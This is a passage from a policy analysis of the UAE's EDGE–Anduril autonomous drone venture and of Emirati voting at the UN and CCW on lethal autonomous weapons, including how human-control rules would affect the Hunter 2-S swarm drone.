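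The Intercept also cites images indicating that Ethiopia imported guided bombs from Al Tariq, another EDGE company, for its air force, which killed many civilians in the Tigray war. A rule against arming militias would not have covered the sale, because the buyer was a government. Sam Perlo-Freeman of the Campaign Against the Arms Trade, a British group that wants an arms embargo on the UAE, argued that state ownership makes EDGE "an agent of Emirati state policy".

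The Intercept was writing about EDGE's joint venture with Anduril. The two companies announced on 13 November 2025 that they would develop and produce autonomous systems for the Middle East and surrounding regions, according to the press release in Joint Forces News' *EDGE Group and Anduril Industries Joint Venture* (2025). The first system is Omen, a drone that takes off vertically and then cruises like an aeroplane, and the UAE agreed to buy the first 50. Omen is not obviously an attack drone, since an Anduril executive described it in UAS Vision's *EDGE Group and Anduril to Form UAE-US Joint Venture* as a rival to much larger aircraft for maritime patrol and special missions, with commercial uses too.

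The Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Must Review an Autonomous Weapons Deal Between UAE and US Companies* calls for oversight to keep the venture's drones away from militias. It cites Amnesty's findings, the UAE's reported dealings with Russian mercenaries and the lack of a parliament that reviews Emirati decisions about war. These are reasonable grounds for scrutiny, but the piece offers no evidence for its prediction that the UAE's next shipments to its allies will include autonomous weapons. It also misdates the venture to December 2025.

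The OECD's *US-UAE Joint Venture to Develop AI-Powered Autonomous Military Drones* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, refers to concerns about future risks from autonomous weapons. The entry deserves almost no weight as criticism of the deal because AI generated the text and a disclaimer warns against treating it as the OECD's official view.

EDGE and Anduril did not respond to The Intercept. In their announcement, they had promised to work with American and Emirati authorities to comply with the law, including trade rules. The UAE has repeatedly denied arming the RSF, but a UN panel of experts found the allegations credible in 2024, and two American intelligence agencies reportedly agreed in 2025 that the country was supplying weapons.

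Export controls could make Omen harder to pass on than an armoured vehicle. UAS Vision reports that American and Emirati controls would apply if the drone carried military equipment, which could give the United States influence over transfers that it may not have with a drone built by Halcon alone. But foreign controls work only if they are enforced. The Ajban vehicles reached Sudan even though they contained French military technology, which presumably needed a French export licence.

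## How the United Arab Emirates votes and speaks on autonomous weapons

The UAE abstained when the UN General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, and voted in favour a year later. It has apparently never explained the change in public. Emirati diplomats say little about these weapons, so most of what is known about the government's position comes from its votes.

### The resolutions and what they asked for

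The table shows the final votes in the full Assembly.

| Year | For–against–abstaining | UAE | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 166–3–15 | In favour | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 164–6–7 | Apparently in favour | That the CCW finish its draft, with a view to negotiations |

The 2023 result comes from Human Rights Watch. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that the UAE voted in favour that year. The UAE's 2025 vote is less certain because the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) confirms the total but doesn't name countries.

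In 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It isn't established whether the UAE was one of them, or how the full Assembly voted.

Each resolution went further than the one before. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2024. The next one set up the first talks that included all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 resolution mentioned future negotiations, which Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* treats as the main point of the text. None of these resolutions required a state to stop developing, buying or exporting a weapon.

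### The paragraph votes of 2023

In 2023, the First Committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the draft before voting on the whole, and these votes are the best evidence of what the UAE disliked. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records that, of these eleven, the UAE voted for all four operative paragraphs, which contain the resolution's requests, and for four of the seven preambular paragraphs, which set out background and concerns. It abstained on the other three and on the draft as a whole.

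The UAE was one of eight states that abstained on the draft as a whole, but it supported all of the draft's requests. The other seven (China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye) also abstained on every operative paragraph.

The UAE probably didn't share Russia's main objection, that the expert group in Geneva is the only proper forum and that the resolution would move the discussion elsewhere. Russia voted against operative paragraphs 3 and 4, and the UAE voted for both.

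The UAE abstained three times, on preambular paragraphs 3, 4 and 7. The seventh acknowledged international and regional conferences on autonomous weapons. Iran complained that the paragraph referred to an event whose organisers had deliberately excluded some states. The UAE may have had a similar complaint, but it has said nothing to confirm this. Iran also objected to the mention of human rights in the sixth paragraph. The UAE clearly didn't share that objection, because it voted for the paragraph.

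Paragraphs 3 and 4 most likely express concern that the weapons raise serious legal, security and ethical problems and could feed an arms race. If so, these are the most interesting of the Emirati abstentions. Even China and India voted for paragraph 3. But objecting to a paragraph didn't oblige a state to abstain on the whole draft. Poland also abstained on both paragraphs and then voted for the resolution.

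This report has no comparable breakdown by country for the later years. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, gives vote totals for individual paragraphs in 2024 but doesn't name the countries. The UAE could have abstained on some paragraphs again and still voted for the resolution.

### A government that rarely mentions the subject

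States often explain a vote in a short speech. Ten countries or groups did so on the 2024 resolution, but the UAE and the Arab Group, the bloc of Arab states at the UN, did not. Neither appears in Reaching Critical Will's 2025 list of such speeches, although the Arab Group spoke that year on other drafts, including those on chemical weapons and nuclear verification.

Two of the UAE's general statements on disarmament don't mention autonomous weapons. In October 2025 the United Arab Emirates (2025) told the First Committee that it wanted "robust regulatory frameworks" against cyberattacks and an outer space free of weapons. It also discussed nuclear weapons, Iran, North Korea and the role of women and young people in disarmament. An earlier speech, apparently given in October 2023, a few weeks before the abstention, stressed the importance of consensus in disarmament. This might explain some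 reluctance to support a contested resolution, but diplomats stress consensus on many subjects.

In both speeches the UAE aligned itself with the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. In 2025 it also endorsed a statement by the Gulf Cooperation Council, whose other members are Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar. The Non-Aligned Movement has in the past called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, so aligning with it is at most an indirect endorsement of a treaty. It is weak evidence of the UAE's own position, because India and Belarus also belong to the movement and both voted against the 2023 resolution.

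Arab states didn't vote as a bloc. Egypt told the First Committee in 2023 that it wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate other military uses of AI, while Saudi Arabia abstained on every paragraph. The Arab Group's joint statement at that meeting was about small arms and ammunition.

The UAE voted to hold the May 2025 consultations in New York, which were open to every state. Neither the UAE nor the Arab Group is among the speakers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), which covers two days of sessions on law, security, technology and ethics. Egypt and Algeria spoke several times, and Iran and Israel also took part.

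By staying silent, the UAE has missed several chances to say what human control it thinks a weapon like the Hunter 2-S should have. Its silence does not show opposition, because many governments with no drone industry also said nothing in New York, and a small disarmament team may have had other priorities.

### Geneva, where one objection is enough

The UAE appears to be a party to the CCW. If it is, its silence has a different effect there, because any party can block an agreement.

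The UAE wasn't among the 42 states that declared the rolling text ready for negotiation in a joint statement Brazil read out in September 2025. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that an updated version had 47 supporters by September 2026, and that other statements, including one from the African parties, brought the total to 76 states. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. It is unclear whether the UAE joined any of the later statements.

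The UAE has not been a prominent speaker in Geneva. Automated Decision Research counted interventions at the expert group's March 2026 session and listed the 26 countries that made at least five. They include Israel, Türkiye, India and South Korea, which all have substantial arms industries. The UAE is not on the list, so it spoke fewer than five times, and perhaps not at all.

The expert group finished its work in September 2026 by agreeing a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, whose country led the talks, said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW has 128 parties in total, so the figure probably means that no party objected,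 rather than that 128 governments actively supported the text. If the UAE is included, it accepted the definition or at least did not object to it.

The CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour at close to a hundred. The United States, Russia and Israel were still opposed. Russia forced the cancellation of some formal meetings by objecting to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

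The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement softened. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it disappointing but said it "could have been much worse". The Express Tribune mentions no Emirati role. As a party, the UAE could have blocked the two-year extension and evidently didn't, but neither did Russia in the end.

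### Did the UAE abstain to protect EDGE?

The timing fits this explanation, since the UAE abstained nine months after ordering its Hunter drones. The government also owns the manufacturer, which gives it an obvious reason to be wary of a process that could end in restrictions.

The details of the UAE's vote on the 2023 resolution don't fit well with an attempt to keep the UN away from EDGE's products. The UAE abstained on the resolution but supported all four operative paragraphs, the part it would have had most reason to oppose. Abstaining also wasn't necessary to protect an arms industry. The United States voted for the resolution while telling the First Committee that the time wasn't right to negotiate a binding instrument, and Australia took much the same position. France, Britain and South Korea, which all export arms on a large scale, also voted in favour.

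The later votes further weaken the explanation. EDGE's interest in autonomy didn't shrink between 2023 and 2024, yet the UAE moved to supporting a more ambitious text. EDGE evidently didn't need an abstention to expand, since it announced its venture with Anduril a week after the First Committee approved the 2025 resolution, and its partnership with SIRBAI came later.

Officials may still have considered EDGE. They may have been cautious about a new process in 2023 and then concluded that it posed no immediate threat. A better test would be a negotiation over binding limits on target selection, where an Emirati objection could protect an EDGE product. The UAE hasn't yet had to take a public position in such a negotiation.

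### Did it follow its partners?

When the UAE abstained on the resolution in 2023, Saudi Arabia was the only Gulf Arab neighbour it could have been following. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar voted for the resolution and for every paragraph put to a vote. Across the twelve First Committee votes on the draft, the UAE sided with those four countries eight times and with Saudi Arabia four times. On the whole text, 17 Arab states voted in favour and only Saudi Arabia, Syria and the UAE abstained.

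In 2024 the UAE stopped abstaining, although Saudi Arabia abstained again. The UAE's vote now matched those of its four smaller neighbours, but they had voted the same way in 2023, so their example alone can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the UAE came to dislike being in such a small minority, with Iran and Syria among the other abstainers, but there is no direct evidence for this.

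The UAE doesn't seem to have followed the United States either. In 2023 the United States voted for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, while the UAE abstained. By late 2025 the United States had turned against UN resolutions on military AI, judging by the title of Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, but the UAE apparently kept voting for the one on autonomous weapons.

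### Did it respond to the wording?

Objections to specific wording best explain the UAE's 2023 abstention, because it separated the paragraphs it accepted from those it didn't. It would have had little reason to do this if it opposed the whole exercise or was simply copying Saudi Arabia. It seems to have accepted the requests but had reservations about parts of the introduction.

Wording is a less convincing explanation for the UAE's change in 2024. The new resolution repeated the language about "serious challenges and concerns", which the UAE had probably declined to support the year before. It also contained further demands, which some governments found harder to accept. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine had voted for the 2023 draft in the First Committee, but all six abstained in the Assembly in 2024, moving in the opposite direction to the UAE. In the First Committee,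 five consecutive operative paragraphs of the 2024 text, probably the ones setting up the New York talks, drew 18 to 20 abstentions each, compared with eight for the paragraph before them.

The drafters may have changed some smaller point that mattered to the UAE, such as the reference to conferences. Or the 2023 vote may have been provisional, cast by diplomats who had no firm instructions on a new subject until a year later. The cause of the shift is unknown, so the shift is not a sound basis for a theory of Emirati policy.

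### Why a yes vote leaves the Hunter 2-S alone

The resolutions are not binding, and the UAE has voted for talks and further drafting, not for limits on any weapon. It can therefore support them and keep making the Hunter 2-S without contradicting itself. It could also argue that the drone already meets the standard under discussion, since EDGE describes it as having a "man-in-the-loop".

Whether a treaty would be different depends on its terms, which states have yet to negotiate. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls the rolling text a good basis for those negotiations but "not an end in itself".

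Whether a treaty applied to the Hunter 2-S drone would depend first on how it defined the weapons it covered. If it covered only autonomous weapons, the drone would fall outside it as long as an operator chooses each target, but could fall inside if a customer can switch off that step. Inspectors would therefore need to see the software settings. A ban on targeting people would affect the drone only if its software can select people as targets.

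Requiring a person to assess each target shortly before the attack would have a clearer effect. The drone can fly farther than it can communicate, so its usable range would shrink by about a quarter unless something relayed the signal. It would also have to break off its attack whenever jamming cut the link.

Requiring an operator to approve each target separately would also limit the swarm. At the edge of radio range, the drones have 12 minutes of flight left. If an operator needs one minute to judge a target, and the swarm sends two drones at each, one person could direct only 24 of a full swarm's 64 drones in that time. The army could add operators, but then the swarm would save less labour. A weaker rule that let one person approve a group of targets at once would largely avoid this problem.

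Rules on transfers might affect EDGE's business more than any of these. The 2025 resolution expressed concern about autonomous weapons spreading to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", and campaigners make a similar complaint about Emirati-made vehicles in Sudan. A treaty with binding rules on transfers could require the UAE to refuse sales where diversion is likely and to check where exported drones end up. These rules would apply only if the UAE joined the treaty, and its votes so far do not commit it to joining.
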